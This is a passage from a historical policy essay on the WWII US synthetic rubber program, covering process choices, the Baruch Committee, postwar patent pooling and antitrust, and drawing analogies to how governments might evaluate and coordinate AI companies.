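The oil companies also disagreed over the choice of raw material. At a meeting of the Office of the Petroleum Coordinator on January 12, some of them argued for starting from butane, which was plentiful, rather than butylene, which was scarce and which refiners needed for high-octane aviation gasoline. Jersey Standard and its associates replied that the country should build new refinery units to produce more butylene, which the government could shift between fuel and rubber as the war required. Both groups had royalties and markets at stake,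 and no government agency could judge between them. Jersey Standard's side won on rubber, and by June officials had given up on butane for most of the program and were redesigning plants to use butylene.

Conant later asked the Petroleum Coordinator's staff how much aviation gasoline the country would lose to the rubber plants. Solo dismisses their reply as "technical double-talk" that gave no answer, but the staff did estimate a loss of 2,000 to 3,000 barrels a day, which one of them called a conflict of about 1 percent. However, the estimate omitted the two most advanced petroleum projects, the Baton Rouge and Humble Oil plants. The staff had excluded Baton Rouge and had no information about Humble.

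### How the farm states broke in

George Johnson, a public power engineer from Nebraska, came to Washington in the first week of January 1942 with a plan to turn the government's surplus grain into industrial alcohol and cattle feed. Officials told him they would not allocate equipment for a new plant. He toured closed textile mills in New England and reported finding almost twice as many cooking vessels as he needed. By his account, officials then said they would reject any plant that required more than 2 percent new material. In April, Stanley Crossland of the Rubber Reserve Company told him that agriculture had no place in the rubber program and suggested that it was unpatriotic to use grain that people would need for food.

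Johnson did better in the Senate, where George Norris of Nebraska listened to him. On February 20 Senator Guy Gillette of Iowa accused the United States Industrial Alcohol Corporation of using its influence in the War Production Board to block new alcohol plants, and said that Jersey Standard controlled the industry. The Senate set up a committee to investigate. It held hearings from March to July with Johnson as its first witness.

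Johnson's strongest argument concerned scarce materials. He later gave the Baruch Committee these figures for plants with a capacity of 100,000 tons a year:

| Needed for the plants | Petroleum | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Copper (tons) | 5,853 | 1,712 |
| Carbon steel (tons) | 121,763 | 5,120 |
| Stainless steel (tons) | 3,568 | 25 |
| Compressors and blowers (horsepower) | 58,633 | 4,000 |

Johnson had a plant of his own to promote. He took the petroleum figures from applications to the War Production Board, and the alcohol figures apparently came from plans for a plant that nobody had built. He may also have left out the equipment for distilling the alcohol. But even if his steel figures were off by a factor of ten, alcohol plants would still have needed less steel. Solo concludes that events confirmed the main claim, that the country could build alcohol plants faster, more cheaply and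 with less scarce equipment.

In early May the War Production Board's Chemicals Branch, which had been warning of a severe alcohol shortage, reported a huge surplus. It now estimated that the country could make 540 million gallons a year instead of 280 million. On May 24 the government raised the alcohol share of the rubber program from 40,000 tons to 220,000, mostly in place of planned butane plants.

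Solo calls the sudden discovery a puzzle and leaves it unsolved. The whiskey distillers probably explain part of it. On January 7 the government had ordered them to turn 60 percent of their capacity over to industrial alcohol. They had plenty of idle equipment, having made 276 million taxable gallons of spirits in 1936 but only 164 million in 1940. But 60 percent of the 1936 output is 166 million gallons, well short of the extra 260 million. The Chemicals Branch found the alcohol only after senators had spent two months asking about it.

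### The outsiders' processes

The hearings also let inventors whom officials had turned away make their case. Waclaw Szukiewicz, a Polish chemist who had escaped to America, had a method for making butadiene from alcohol, which newspapers called the "Polish process". The Publicker company, a large independent alcohol producer in Philadelphia, sponsored him and said factories in Poland had used the method for years. When senators asked Jones what he would do if Publicker told him that its process was quick and cheap to build and needed little scarce material, he answered, "I would not believe it."

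Donald Nelson, who headed the War Production Board, decided in May that Publicker's work was still at the laboratory stage and told the company to build a pilot plant. By August he had asked Jones to give the company a plant with a capacity of 10,000 tons.

Eugene Houdry, a well-known refining engineer backed by Sun Oil, offered a one-step method for turning butane into butadiene. Crossland responded only by suggesting that Phillips Petroleum might like to look at it. Phillips could reasonably judge whether the process suited its own business, but it had no reason to consider whether the process would save steel for the Navy.

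The most distinguished outsider was Chaim Weizmann, a chemist who had helped the Allies in the First World War and later became president of Israel. Winston Churchill sent him to Washington in 1942. Weizmann proposed fermenting grain into butyl alcohol and acetone. The butyl alcohol would be converted to very pure butylene and then to butadiene. The acetone would be converted to isoprene, the building block of natural rubber, to make a softer material for blending. On May 15 he presented the plan to a committee that included Dr. Weidlein, the Rubber Reserve Company's part-time technical adviser. Its members told him that purifying butadiene was not a problem, that nobody needed acetone, and that the country had no spare capacity for butyl alcohol. Purification was a major problem throughout the war, and Weizmann insisted that existing plants could easily have made the alcohol.

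Weizmann also asked Weidlein why the program was starting from butane when it could start from butylene. Weidlein defended butane, but officials switched to butylene a few weeks later. Weizmann told the Baruch Committee that the error had delayed the program by six months, and he blamed the oil companies for how he had been treated. Solo is more cautious about the motive, but he found no sign that anyone competent had evaluated Weizmann's proposals.

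Nelson also dealt with outsiders who deserved less attention, such as Dr. Castro, a dentist who claimed he could make natural rubber but refused to say how. Nelson thought the claim sounded fantastic and proposed that Castro explain his method to a group of eminent scientists. Officials who could not evaluate processes had trouble telling Houdry from Castro. They could investigate everyone, which took time they did not have, or rely on a company's size and reputation.

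The government did employ chemists who understood butadiene. The Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, had developed a way to make it from grain through butylene glycol, and the department eventually submitted nine processes that used farm products. Its scientists had to borrow equipment to continue their work, and the people choosing processes did not ask for their advice. When Claude Wickard, the secretary of agriculture, wrote to Baruch that the glycol method should "not be overlooked", Baruch replied that agencies which kept shifting position might find a better process "but only after the war has been lost." Solo uses this case to distinguish between having technical competence somewhere in the government and being able to use it to make decisions.

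### The Rubber Supply Act and the veto

On July 22 both houses of Congress passed the Rubber Supply Act, which would have created a new agency to make rubber from alcohol "produced from agricultural or forest products." The agency would have answered only to Congress and could have claimed equipment and materials ahead of every other war program.

Roosevelt vetoed the bill on August 6. He objected that an agency with absolute priority would make it impossible to allocate materials according to each program's importance to the war. That was a strong objection, because other war programs needed the same equipment. But he admitted that officials running the existing program might have made serious mistakes through misinformation, misconception or "even partiality", and he appointed the Baruch Committee to investigate.

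Congress favored farmers at least as much as the Rubber Reserve Company favored oil companies. The act would have replaced one technically unreviewed choice with another. But its supporters did get a public examination of the program.

### The Baruch Committee's choice

Jones told the committee that he had been "leaning heavily on the rubber industry", whose representatives had worked in his building since July 1940. He said that nobody in the industry would try to cheat the government, and Solo mostly agrees with him. But although a businessman knows whether he is charging a fair price, he does not know whether his process will use equipment that another war program needs more, or whether a rival could get a plant running sooner. The Justice Department made the same criticism more sharply in a July memorandum, complaining that disinterested experts had never checked the program for the officials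 who ran it.

Solo noticed that engineers from Publicker, Seagram, Sun Oil, Phillips and Jersey Standard disagreed strictly along company lines. He found no case in which a Jersey Standard engineer preferred Houdry's process or a Sun Oil engineer preferred Jersey Standard's. The engineers were all competent and probably believed what they said.

Company loyalty affected construction as well as the choice of process. A staff memorandum of August 17 describes a discussion in which the man in charge of building the plants asked whether to design them for long use after the war or to last seven or eight years, which would determine how much steel he needed. Another participant pointed out that the engineering firms had worked for oil companies for years and expected to do so again, but would probably build only one plant for the government. They had little reason to annoy their regular clients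 by cutting corners.

The committee could have compared the processes, since Conant was a chemist, Compton was a physicist, and two dozen technical experts helped them. But it had only thirty-five days and did not try to settle the dispute. Nelson and Ferdinand Eberstadt, the chairman of the Army and Navy Munitions Board, urged it to leave the program alone. Eberstadt conceded that the balance between petroleum and alcohol might be wrong because nobody had realized in time how much alcohol was available. But he thought any large change would cause delay and confusion, and that the plants were worth finishing even if they were out of date when they opened.

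The committee agreed. It expected better processes to be proven before the plants had made much rubber, but it advised the new administrator to "bull the present program through." He could add projects but should not replace any. For the farm states, the committee recommended one more alcohol plant of 27,000 tons, near the grain fields, which the administrator was to reconsider in about six months. By then Congress had lost interest, and he canceled the plant.

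Solo describes the committee's attention to Weizmann and Houdry as a ritual. Even so, the freeze was probably right, because redesigning the butane plants had already caused months of delay and another review would have caused more. The timing was also lucky. The September freeze preserved the 220,000 tons of alcohol capacity that the Gillette hearings had helped to win, whereas a freeze in April would have come when the program had almost none.

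### What the Rubber Director could do

The committee wanted the administrator to have full authority over research, construction and operation. William Jeffers, the first Rubber Director, was good at bureaucratic fights and won scarce construction materials that were also in demand for other programs. According to American Affairs, he called the committee's report his "chart and Bible". This suited his main task, which was to finish what others had designed. He was not a chemist, and the committee had told him not to reopen the choice of processes.

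The Rubber Director had less authority than the committee had wanted. Roosevelt placed his office inside the War Production Board but let him report directly to the White House, so Nelson was nominally his superior but could not control him. The Director also could not command the military. In October 1943 Colonel Dewey, who had succeeded Jeffers, invited a Soviet delegation to see the rubber plants at Baton Rouge. The Army cleared only the alcohol plant, and the visitors arrived expecting a tour that Dewey could not arrange. Howard, an executive at the oil company Jersey Standard, got the permission Dewey could not by telephoning Edward Stettinius, by then under secretary of state.

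The Director's office did acquire some analysts. On August 31, 1944, it published an economic study of the industry that included a comparison of transport costs for different plant locations. By then Jeffers's successor had resigned and recommended abolishing the office.

### Who was right about alcohol

Petroleum plants produced less butadiene in 1943 than most people had expected. According to American Affairs, alcohol plants made up a third of planned butadiene capacity that year but supplied 83 percent of the butadiene used in GR-S. For each ton of planned capacity, they produced almost ten times as much as the petroleum plants.

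By a rough calculation, if the government had kept the April program's 40,000 tons of alcohol capacity instead of raising it to 220,000, and each kind of plant had performed as it actually did, the country would have lost about two-thirds of its GR-S in 1943. It would have had to replace that rubber from a natural rubber stockpile that was already dangerously low. American Affairs says that the war effort would have collapsed. That is harder to establish, because officials could also have rationed more strictly, but they would have had very little room for error.

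Petroleum was the better source of butadiene in the long run. In 1945 butadiene cost 41 cents a pound from alcohol and 10.5 cents from petroleum. At those prices, 100,000 long tons of GR-S cost about $55 million more to make from alcohol. The extra cost was reasonable while petroleum plants could not yet supply the rubber, but wasteful once they could. Solo adds that grain already in government warehouses cost the country nothing extra to use, so the market price overstated the real expense in 1942.

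Petroleum was therefore a good basis for a permanent industry but a poor one for producing rubber in 1943. The oil companies naturally cared about the permanent industry. A government at war should have cared most about production in 1943, but nobody in it had both the knowledge and the authority to say so.

As far as cost goes, the officials' original choice was reasonable given the information they had. Nelson also testified that only the oil companies and Union Carbide had done enough engineering to start building. At a meeting on May 20, he had asked the Department of Agriculture whether any other alcohol process was ready, and it could not name one. But the government already had some of the information the officials were missing. It ordered the distillers to make industrial alcohol five days before it announced the 400,000-ton rubber target, and apparently no one connected the two decisions.

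The oil companies gained from the choice, and American Affairs says that they argued against the alcohol plants that saved the program. Those who think they manipulated the choice can cite this, but it can be explained without a plot. Solo, one of the program's most thorough critics, did not think the companies had conspired to take it over. He wrote that they dominated it "because they had created it" and deserved credit for doing so. The rescue of 1943 also owed much to Union Carbide, a large company that had been in the program since May 1941. Its process must have accounted for most of the alcohol program, since Nelson mentioned only 20,000 tons for the glycol process and 10,000 for the Polish one. The outsiders were right about the raw material, but their own processes contributed little.

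Officials' ignorance sometimes worked against the oil companies. Field writes that Jones lacked the experience to judge a rubber program designed by an oil company with an interest in it, and that he reacted by stalling. He refused Jersey Standard's proposals in 1940 and 1941, then relied on the company in 1942, with no independent technical basis for either decision. Companies with an interest in the outcome set the technical direction, and the government mainly decided when to pay.

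### Carbon black

The War Production Board had similar trouble with carbon black, a fine soot that tire makers add to rubber to strengthen it. *Industrial Transitions in the Black* (2021), a study of the program's wartime records, concludes that industry dominated its relations with the government. The Board could not settle disputes between synthetic rubber companies and carbon black companies, or report on them effectively. It also failed to stop the carbon black companies from controlling prices and product specifications and from deciding which government-financed plants went ahead.

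The carbon black companies kept control even over their own prices. This was the important difference from GR-S, where the rubber program's cost-plus contracts gave the government real power over profits but did little to help it choose between processes.

The industry made technical progress under its own control. According to *Industrial Transitions in the Black*, the companies had discovered better methods in their own laboratories before and during the war, and they used government research, purchases and construction contracts to turn these into high-efficiency production. The country got a more productive industry, and the companies decided what form it took. A government that only wants more output may accept that exchange, but it is a worse one for a government that wants companies to do something they would not choose themselves.

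### Whether governments can judge AI companies

Governments now have a kind of tester that the Rubber Reserve Company lacked. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The US Department of Commerce has a similar body, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave them access voluntarily. Independent groups, such as the nonprofit METR, also measure what models can do.

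An engineer can put tires on a truck and count the miles without knowing how the factory made the rubber, and a tester can find out whether a finished AI model will help someone break into a computer network without knowing how the company built it. Tests like these let a government check some of a company's claims about its products. Officials in 1942 could not have used such tests to learn which of several unbuilt plants would start first or use the least steel.

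A government that coordinated AI companies would face many claims that it could not check by testing released models. One company might say it needed a new data center when a cheaper training method would do. Another might say a safety measure would delay its next model by six months. To judge such claims, officials would need to see training records and to have people who could tell when the records were incomplete.

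Officials could also run their own comparisons. Nelson told the Baruch Committee that one of the original mistakes was not surveying all the rubber processes in 1940 and 1941, when experiments would have cost little. The equivalent for AI would be enough government computing power to try rival training or safety methods on small models. Small trials can mislead, as the oil companies discovered when processes that worked in the laboratory ran into trouble in full-sized plants. But they would still give officials some evidence that did not come from a company with a stake in the answer.

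Rival companies are another source of information. In 1942 Sun Oil and Publicker quickly pointed out weaknesses in the official program, and AI companies would presumably do the same to one another. But the rivals also had processes to sell, so hearing every side helps only if someone on the government's staff can tell which claims are sound.

Most of the relevant experts work for the companies. Officials could hire some of them permanently, which would at least remove the worry that advisers expect to return to their old firms. Officials would also have to listen to these experts. A testing institute could easily end up like the Peoria laboratory, with good scientists whom nobody consults before signing a contract. One remedy would be to require a written assessment from the institute before any large award, and a public explanation whenever officials overruled it.

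The reviewers would need to be in place before a crisis. By September 1942 even Conant and Compton, who could follow the chemistry, thought it was too late to reopen the choice of processes. Officials who hired AI experts only after an emergency began would probably get the same advice, and it might again be correct.

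## Whether firms kept innovating after they pooled patents

Conant and Compton could advise against reopening the choice of processes in 1942 because the product was settled. Germany made 70,000 metric tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, according to De Guzman, and American engineers had to learn to make something similar in much larger amounts. AI companies are still changing their methods, so a government that coordinated them would have to consider what they invented next as well as what they built. The rubber companies went on sharing research for years after the war, and the results of that research are more relevant to AI than the amount of rubber they made in 1944.

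### The cooperative research program

In 1942 the government began to pay for research as well as construction. *Some Recent Contributions to Synthetic Rubber Research* (1946), an article on work at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reports that many company and university laboratories took part, and that Bell was invited because of its earlier work on synthetic polymers (materials made of long chain molecules). According to PSLC, a teaching website about polymers, there were eleven university groups, including Carl Marvel's at Illinois and Izaak Kolthoff's at Minnesota.

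*Transcript of an Interview* (Greer and Morris, 1985) records the historian Peter Morris's interview with Paul Greer, a chemical engineer who joined the program in 1943 and headed its research and development from 1950 to 1955. The University of Akron ran the government's pilot plant and testing laboratory in Akron, Ohio, where chemists could take a recipe from a test tube to a batch of several hundred gallons. Tire companies made trial tires from promising batches, and drivers in San Antonio, Texas, drove on them until they wore out.

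By June 1952 the government had spent $40.9 million on research. Solo reports that companies received $24.4 million of this, universities $12.9 million, and other recipients $3.6 million. Almost none of the work took place in government laboratories under government scientists. Committees of company and university representatives distributed between $4 million and $8 million a year, much of it to their own institutions. For a time Greer reported to scientists on loan from Firestone, Goodrich, United States Rubber and Goodyear, who rotated every six months.

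Participants sent in their results, and officials circulated them. *The Synthetic Rubber Project*, a guide to the surviving records, counts about 8,000 technical reports on meetings, experiments and tire tests. It dates the end of the program to 1953, while Morris's history of the research continues to 1956. The National Science Foundation wound up the last university projects after the government sold its plants in 1955, and Greer, the last staff member, left in 1957.

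Congress ended the free exchange of Buna S inventions in 1946, and for the next three years a company could charge outsiders a reasonable royalty on inventions it had paid for itself. From March 1949, every company that ran a GR-S plant worked under a government contract that subsidized its research and gave the government free rights to any general-purpose synthetic rubber it developed, no matter who had paid for the work. The styrene agreement ended in 1948, and the butadiene and butyl agreements ended in 1952.

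Solo writes that the companies pressed for these agreements to end and that the Rubber Reserve Company resisted. He presumed the companies wanted to build up private know-how before the government sold the plants. In the meantime they did an unknown amount of secret research, and he thought this would discourage newcomers from bidding for the plants.

### Cold rubber

The first big postwar advance was combining butadiene and styrene at a lower temperature, which made the chains more regular and the rubber more flexible and longer-wearing. Plants needed refrigeration for the reactors but could keep most of their other equipment.

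Goodrich had known about this before the war. Its research chiefs told Solo that it had held nine patents covering a complete cold process and had put them all into the pool. It suggested making cold rubber during the war, but refrigeration machinery was too scarce, and tire makers did not want to adjust their factories to another new material. When Solo asked why Goodrich had not gone back to the idea in peacetime, the researchers said it no longer interested them, because under their government contract the company could not profit from any improvement in GR-S.

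Phillips Petroleum had more reason to innovate because it made butadiene but did not run a GR-S plant, and it hoped to enter the rubber business after the government sold its plants. American investigators had brought back German laboratory work on cold polymerization in 1945. In Solo's account, Phillips developed this work through the pilot-plant stage on its own, and the RFC followed only in 1949.

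Greer instead called cold rubber the main achievement of the program's research. He said that John Livingston, a program official, brought the idea back from Germany, and that the program's chemists then looked for a recipe that would work quickly in the cold without forming gel, a tangled material that spoils tires. His dates are hard to reconcile with Solo's. The program was already road-testing tires containing cold rubber in October 1947, and half of the operating capacity had switched to it by the end of 1949, so the RFC could hardly have started from nothing that year.

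Solo and Greer also disagree about funding. Solo says Phillips had no research contract while it was making its discoveries, whereas Greer remembered that Phillips made the rubber for the 1947 test under an agreement with the program. Phillips probably took much of the early initiative, and the program tested the rubber and got it into production. In both accounts, the company that had owned the patents before the war did little with them.

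### Oil-extended rubber and the patent fight

GR-S straight from the reactor can be too tough for a tire factory to work. Manufacturers therefore added a chemical that kept the polymer chains short, which made the rubber softer but weaker. Emmett Pfau, a young chemist at Goodrich, thought they could leave the chains long and soften the rubber with cheap oil. His laboratory experiments worked, but Goodrich's managers were not interested, so he took the idea to General Tire, which hired him. The resulting tread rubber was better, and its raw materials cost perhaps 20 percent less.

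General Tire ran a GR-S plant for the government but did not develop its new rubber there, because it would have had to reveal the process. Instead, it worked in Canada with Polymer Corporation, a state-owned company that had to make a profit to survive. They had the rubber on the market in 1951.

In October 1950, when the Korean War had made rubber scarce again, General Tire's representatives told officials in Washington that they could make 22 percent more rubber without using any more critical materials. They would not explain how until the government agreed to pay. Officials replied that they could not buy a method without seeing it and that they might already know about it. Early in 1951 Goodyear's representatives brought a process that used extra oil, and the government put it into production. Solo, however, says that officials guessed General Tire's secret and commissioned a rival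 to develop it.

The program had come close to the discovery three years earlier. One batch in the October 1947 tests was so stiff that the tire maker mixed in about 20 percent oil, four times the usual amount, and the tires wore well. Greer said nobody paid much attention because everyone wanted natural rubber then.

The legal dispute lasted twenty-four years. Greer, who testified in it, recalled that General Tire applied for a patent in November 1950, that the Patent Office refused, and that a judge made the office grant the patent in December 1960. Firestone would not pay royalties. In 1972 a federal court in Cleveland upheld the patent and found that the invention apparently lay outside General Tire's research agreement with the government. An appeals court agreed in 1973 that the patent was valid but ruled that the agreement covered the invention, so the government could license it to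 anyone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1974.

The appeals ruling weakens Solo's argument that the important inventions came from companies outside the program. He counted General Tire as an outsider until about 1950, but according to a White House report from that year, which he quotes in a footnote, all the companies running GR-S plants had been under research contracts since March 1949. His point about motive still holds. He wrote that these companies "were (or thought themselves to be)" free to profit, and General Tire certainly acted as if it were, keeping the work secret and taking it abroad for that reason. The case also showed other companies that the government might claim an invention years after they had paid for it.

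### Smaller improvements

Solo found the same pattern in four lesser advances.

| Advance | Company | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| A catalyst said to raise the yield of butadiene by 20 percent | Dow Chemical, with Polymer | Sales of the catalyst |
| Mixing carbon black into rubber while it is still liquid | General Tire | Cheaper mixing and shipping |
| Butyl inner tubes that do not crack in the cold | Polymer | Canadian customers, who had the worst problems |
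| Carbon black that makes treads wear longer | Phillips | A new use for refinery by-products |

Jersey Standard said it had also solved the problem with butyl, and disputed Polymer's claim to be first. But its fixed royalty and fee gave it little reason to hurry in the United States. The program did no butyl research of its own, out of deference to Jersey Standard, and likewise left the yield of butadiene to the oil companies.

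Officials eventually brought Phillips and General Tire into the research program on the usual terms. Solo found no record of another significant invention from either company after it joined. This suggests that joining may have reduced innovation, but he was writing only a few years later, and two companies are a small sample.

### Synthetic "natural" rubber

From the beginning, the government most wanted a synthetic rubber that could replace natural rubber in heavy truck and aircraft tires. GR-S heats up too much when a large tire flexes under load. The solution was to link isoprene units in the same regular arrangement as in natural rubber, which chemists had never managed.

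According to Greer, Goodrich announced in December 1954 that it had made a synthetic version of natural rubber. Its chemists had been trying to make a better plastic with a new catalyst from the German chemist Karl Ziegler when an infrared test of their product showed features of natural rubber. Firestone announced a different method, using lithium, in early 1955, and Goodyear also had a method. Solo dates all three announcements to six months after the sale of the plants, probably because he relied on articles and conference papers from that autumn. Greer's date for Goodrich is more likely to be right, since his office wrote to the company about the news while he was still in charge of research.

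All three companies had government research contracts, but this work was not among their assigned projects. Goodrich said it had used its own money and that the contract did not apply. The Justice Department sued, arguing that the contract covered any rubber of this type, regardless of who had paid for it. Greer agreed with the department's reading. Firestone avoided the dispute by publishing its process.

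Solo thought this was the program's worst failure. He reasoned that either the companies could have solved the government's main problem and the program failed to get them to do so, or they had solved it with government money and officials had not noticed. When Morris asked Greer whether companies had deliberately held back inventions until they no longer had to share them, Greer said he did not believe they had. He said that the Ziegler catalysts were the only basically new development and that companies could not have used them so quickly without the research they had done in the program. Ziegler made his discovery only in 1953, which explains Goodrich's timing without any deliberate delay. It does not explain Firestone's timing, because Firestone used lithium, a different route.

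Goodrich's decisive idea came from Germany, not from the American pool or American competition. Greer also remembered that Avery Morton, whom the program supported at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a method not far from Ziegler's that "didn't quite make the grade."

### Whether the research program failed

Morris (2017) concludes in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, a reissue of his 1989 history, that the program ultimately failed and that vigorous competition is the best way to stimulate innovation. He thinks such government programs are much better at improving existing products than at creating wholly new ones.

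Solo's verdict was at least as harsh. He blamed the way the government had organized the work rather than government research as such, because the government had only paid the bills. The companies and universities that received the money also ran the committees, and the government still lacked experts who could demand results from them. No one was responsible for finding a good idea in the reports and getting it into a plant. The program had removed the prospect of profit and the threat of competition, and officials had not replaced them.

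Participants remembered the program very differently. Greer told Morris that the government should do any similar job in just about the same way. He believed that the wartime research had laid the foundation of modern polymer science and trained many of the people in the field. He also thought that without cold rubber and oil extension the government would have sold its plants for little more than scrap value. De Guzman quotes an account crediting the program with perfecting SBR, the modern name for GR-S.

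GR-S improved greatly. Wartime GR-S treads wore out sooner than natural rubber ones, but by the 1950s, according to the estimates Solo collected, treads made with cold rubber and better carbon black lasted 10 to 30 percent longer than natural ones, and treads took more than half of the new rubber in a tire. When the Army found in Korea that some of its rubber equipment turned brittle in winter, the program could supply a more suitable rubber that its Akron laboratory had already made.

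Cold rubber and oil-extended rubber were both improvements to an existing product, which Morris thinks such programs do well. He has less evidence that they are worse at creating new products, since that conclusion depends mostly on synthetic natural rubber, a single case that started with a foreign discovery. There is also no comparable American industry without a patent pool to show what the same companies would have invented on their own.

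The outsiders also depended on the program and its members. Phillips built on German research that government teams had brought home, and the program road-tested Phillips's rubber. Pfau worked out his idea in the laboratory of Goodrich, which had a government contract. A pool may therefore produce ideas that its members have no reason to develop, and companies that stand to gain can develop them. This worked tolerably well for rubber, but only because some companies stayed out of the pool or thought they had.

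### A fixed recipe and a moving frontier

*Transcript of an Interview* (Green, Asbury and Morris, 1985) shows how quickly a company could rebuild know-how when the product was already known to work. Willard Asbury, who managed research at Jersey Standard in the 1940s, recalled that his colleague Byron Vanderbilt worked out a process for GR-S by November 1939. The company had a pilot plant running the following May and a small commercial plant about a year later. Vanderbilt had learned the key ingredient for controlling the polymer chains from an early look at a German patent application for a related rubber. He later disclosed his results to the companies' technical committee, and Asbury thought that the whole program adopted Vanderbilt's formula.

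Making more of a known product could still go wrong. Donald Green, who designed Jersey Standard's butyl plants, said that company executives promised the government they would triple the Baton Rouge plant's capacity, based on something they had seen in the laboratory a day or two before. At three times their intended rate, the reactors clogged, and engineers kept stopping the plant to try changes. A plant in Sarnia, Ontario, ran the same equipment at its intended rate and worked well.

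Much of AI development resembles this kind of work. Companies have to build data centers, connect them to power, obtain chips and keep thousands of them working through long training runs. They also repeat proven methods on a larger scale. Rivals could share building designs, records of equipment failures and ways to protect models from theft, and the rubber program's record suggests that they would benefit. Making existing models cheaper or more reliable is more like developing cold rubber, where the program at least helped.

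Inventing a new training method, or getting a very capable model to reliably follow instructions, is more like the search for a synthetic version of natural rubber. Committees could assign projects toward that goal for a decade without reaching it. Nobody has built the AGI that the U.S.-China Commission wants Congress to fund, so there is no foreign version to copy. Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether an advanced AI system is safe.

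Invention is also harder to separate from production in AI. A second GR-S plant made more of the same rubber, but a larger training run with the same method usually produces a more capable model. So even if a pool slowed invention, its members could still develop models with new abilities through larger training runs.

### What AI companies would lose by sharing

A company that licenses a patent can charge for its use, and the license can expire, but a company that shares a secret cannot take it back. General Tire could not prove the value of its process without revealing it, and officials would not pay for something they had not seen. An AI company with a better way to train models would have the same problem, and rivals could copy its method much faster. A rubber company might have to rebuild part of a plant to use a rival's method, but an AI company with enough computers might be able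 to try one within weeks.

The rubber companies also had other sources of income. The Big Four gave up their compounding secrets but kept their brands, dealers and tire factories, and Jersey Standard still sold oil. A company whose main product is an AI model may have little of value besides the know-how behind it. It would presumably want far more than a small fixed royalty for sharing that know-how, or would share only what it no longer needed.

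Officials could reduce the damage to innovation by rewarding results. They might buy a method after independent tests had confirmed its value, or let the inventor use it alone for a year before others could see it. Solo thought that the program could have found substitutes for market competition but never tried. IG Farben had some, which gave people within one company reasons to outdo one another. Green remembered several of its groups working on friendly terms toward the same goal by different routes, and said that its chemists received a share of what their patents earned. Morris suspected, however, that some of the rivalry between the company's laboratories existed only because neither would give up its project.

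### When a weaker motive might help

If the rubber pool did weaken its members' motive to invent, that was a defect, because everyone wanted better rubber sooner. An AI company that must share each discovery also gains less by making it first, so it has less reason to race. That is a defect if officials want the fastest possible progress, but it could be a merit if they want a slower pace, as some AI executives have said they do in 2026. This is an inference from the rubber record that Solo, Morris and the participants did not make.

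Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone did their most important postwar research in private while they were members of the program, and the result surprised officials. An AI pool could also push research out of sight, which would be worse for safety than open competition. Companies outside the pool, whether American newcomers or foreign rivals, would keep their motive to race, as Phillips and Polymer did. Slower invention also might not slow the growth of AI capabilities much, since members could still train larger models with the methods they already had.

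Pooling patents could also slow safety research. Goodrich neglected cold rubber because the company could not profit from it, and an AI company might neglect a new safety method for the same reason. A government that used pooling to slow the AI race would have to pay generously and separately for discoveries that made AI safer.

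## How antitrust law treated cooperation between rivals, then and now

The Sherman Act of 1890 restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to pool inventions or to slow down. The rubber companies needed the Justice Department's consent before they could share patents. In 2026 some AI executives asked Washington for similar permission, mainly so that their companies could slow down together.

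### Why Jersey Standard gave up its cooperative

Jersey Standard described its planned cooperative rubber company to the Army and Navy Munitions Board on November 19, 1939, before putting the plan forward. According to Solo, Jersey Standard wanted a request or directive that would lend the plan prestige and perhaps protect it from legal attack, and it could treat the board's letter of support as one. But the board had no authority over prosecutions, so its letter would have given little protection against Thurman Arnold's antitrust lawyers.

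Arnold would have seen one company controlling the basic patents for a new industry. Solo found Arnold's likely reaction easy to imagine, but wrote that Jersey Standard dropped the plan "ostensibly" for fear of an antitrust attack, which suggests he did not entirely trust that explanation. Goodrich and Goodyear had their own synthetic rubbers and may not have wanted a minority share in a rival's company.

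The fear of antitrust liability was reasonable. In May 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* and held that price fixing between competitors is illegal whatever their reasons. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, still cites the case as a basis for the rule that AI companies have to worry about.

Jersey Standard also belonged to a much larger patent combine, Catalytic Research Associates. In August 1939, a week before Germany invaded Poland, eight companies agreed to share their work on refining oil with catalysts. The group included IG Farben, Royal Dutch Shell, the Texas Company, M. W. Kellogg and Universal Oil Products. The Justice Department later described it as a giant patent pool meant to crush competition and dominate the world's petroleum markets.

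Solo took no side on that accusation, but he explained how such a pool could do harm. If one group owns the basic patents in a field, an outsider who invents an improvement can sell it only to that group, because nobody else may legally use it. The group can then offer a low price or ignore the invention. Its members also have less need to invent, since no competitor is likely to overtake them. Howard had refused Goodyear an exclusive Buna license, and Solo asked why exclusive control was any safer with Jersey Standard.

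### What the Justice Department allowed and what it punished

American Affairs calls Attorney General Biddle's approval of patent pooling in December 1941 an exemption from antitrust law, but cites no statute or court order. An attorney general cannot repeal an act of Congress, so Biddle probably promised not to prosecute. That would not have stopped a competitor or customer from suing. Congress provided firmer protection in June 1942, when it let the chairman of the War Production Board certify that an agreement he had requested would help the war. Nobody could bring an antitrust case over a certified agreement.

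The rubber companies faced little danger from private suits because the Rubber Reserve Company bought the plants' output. If the pool had raised prices, the government, which had approved it, would have borne most of the harm. AI companies sell to millions of people and businesses, any of whom might object to an agreement between them.

Biddle's approval covered the new wartime cooperation but not Jersey Standard's earlier conduct. The department kept investigating the company's dealings with IG Farben, and the consent decree of March 1942 required the company to license the disputed patents to any applicant, apparently without royalties during the war. The company, several subsidiaries and some of its executives also pleaded no contest to criminal charges and paid fines totaling $50,000.

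American Affairs gives a different account, in which Roosevelt exempted Jersey Standard from antitrust action a few days after Arnold testified to the Truman committee. That is hard to reconcile with the company having just settled its case. The magazine may mean a general policy Roosevelt approved that month, which let the Justice Department postpone antitrust cases that interfered with war production.

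### Whether the cartel caused the shortage

William Farish, Jersey Standard's president, rejected Arnold's charge that the company's cartel with IG Farben had caused the whole rubber shortage. He said the German agreements had helped the country far more than they had hurt it, by giving American industry Buna rubber and processes for making aviation gasoline and toluol, an ingredient of TNT.

Arnold's claim about the whole shortage is hard to defend, because officials put off Jersey Standard's proposals for reasons unrelated to patents. Natural rubber was cheaper, so companies were unlikely to build large plants without public money, even if they could use the patents freely. Howard had also opposed selling the Buna rights to the natural rubber cartel.

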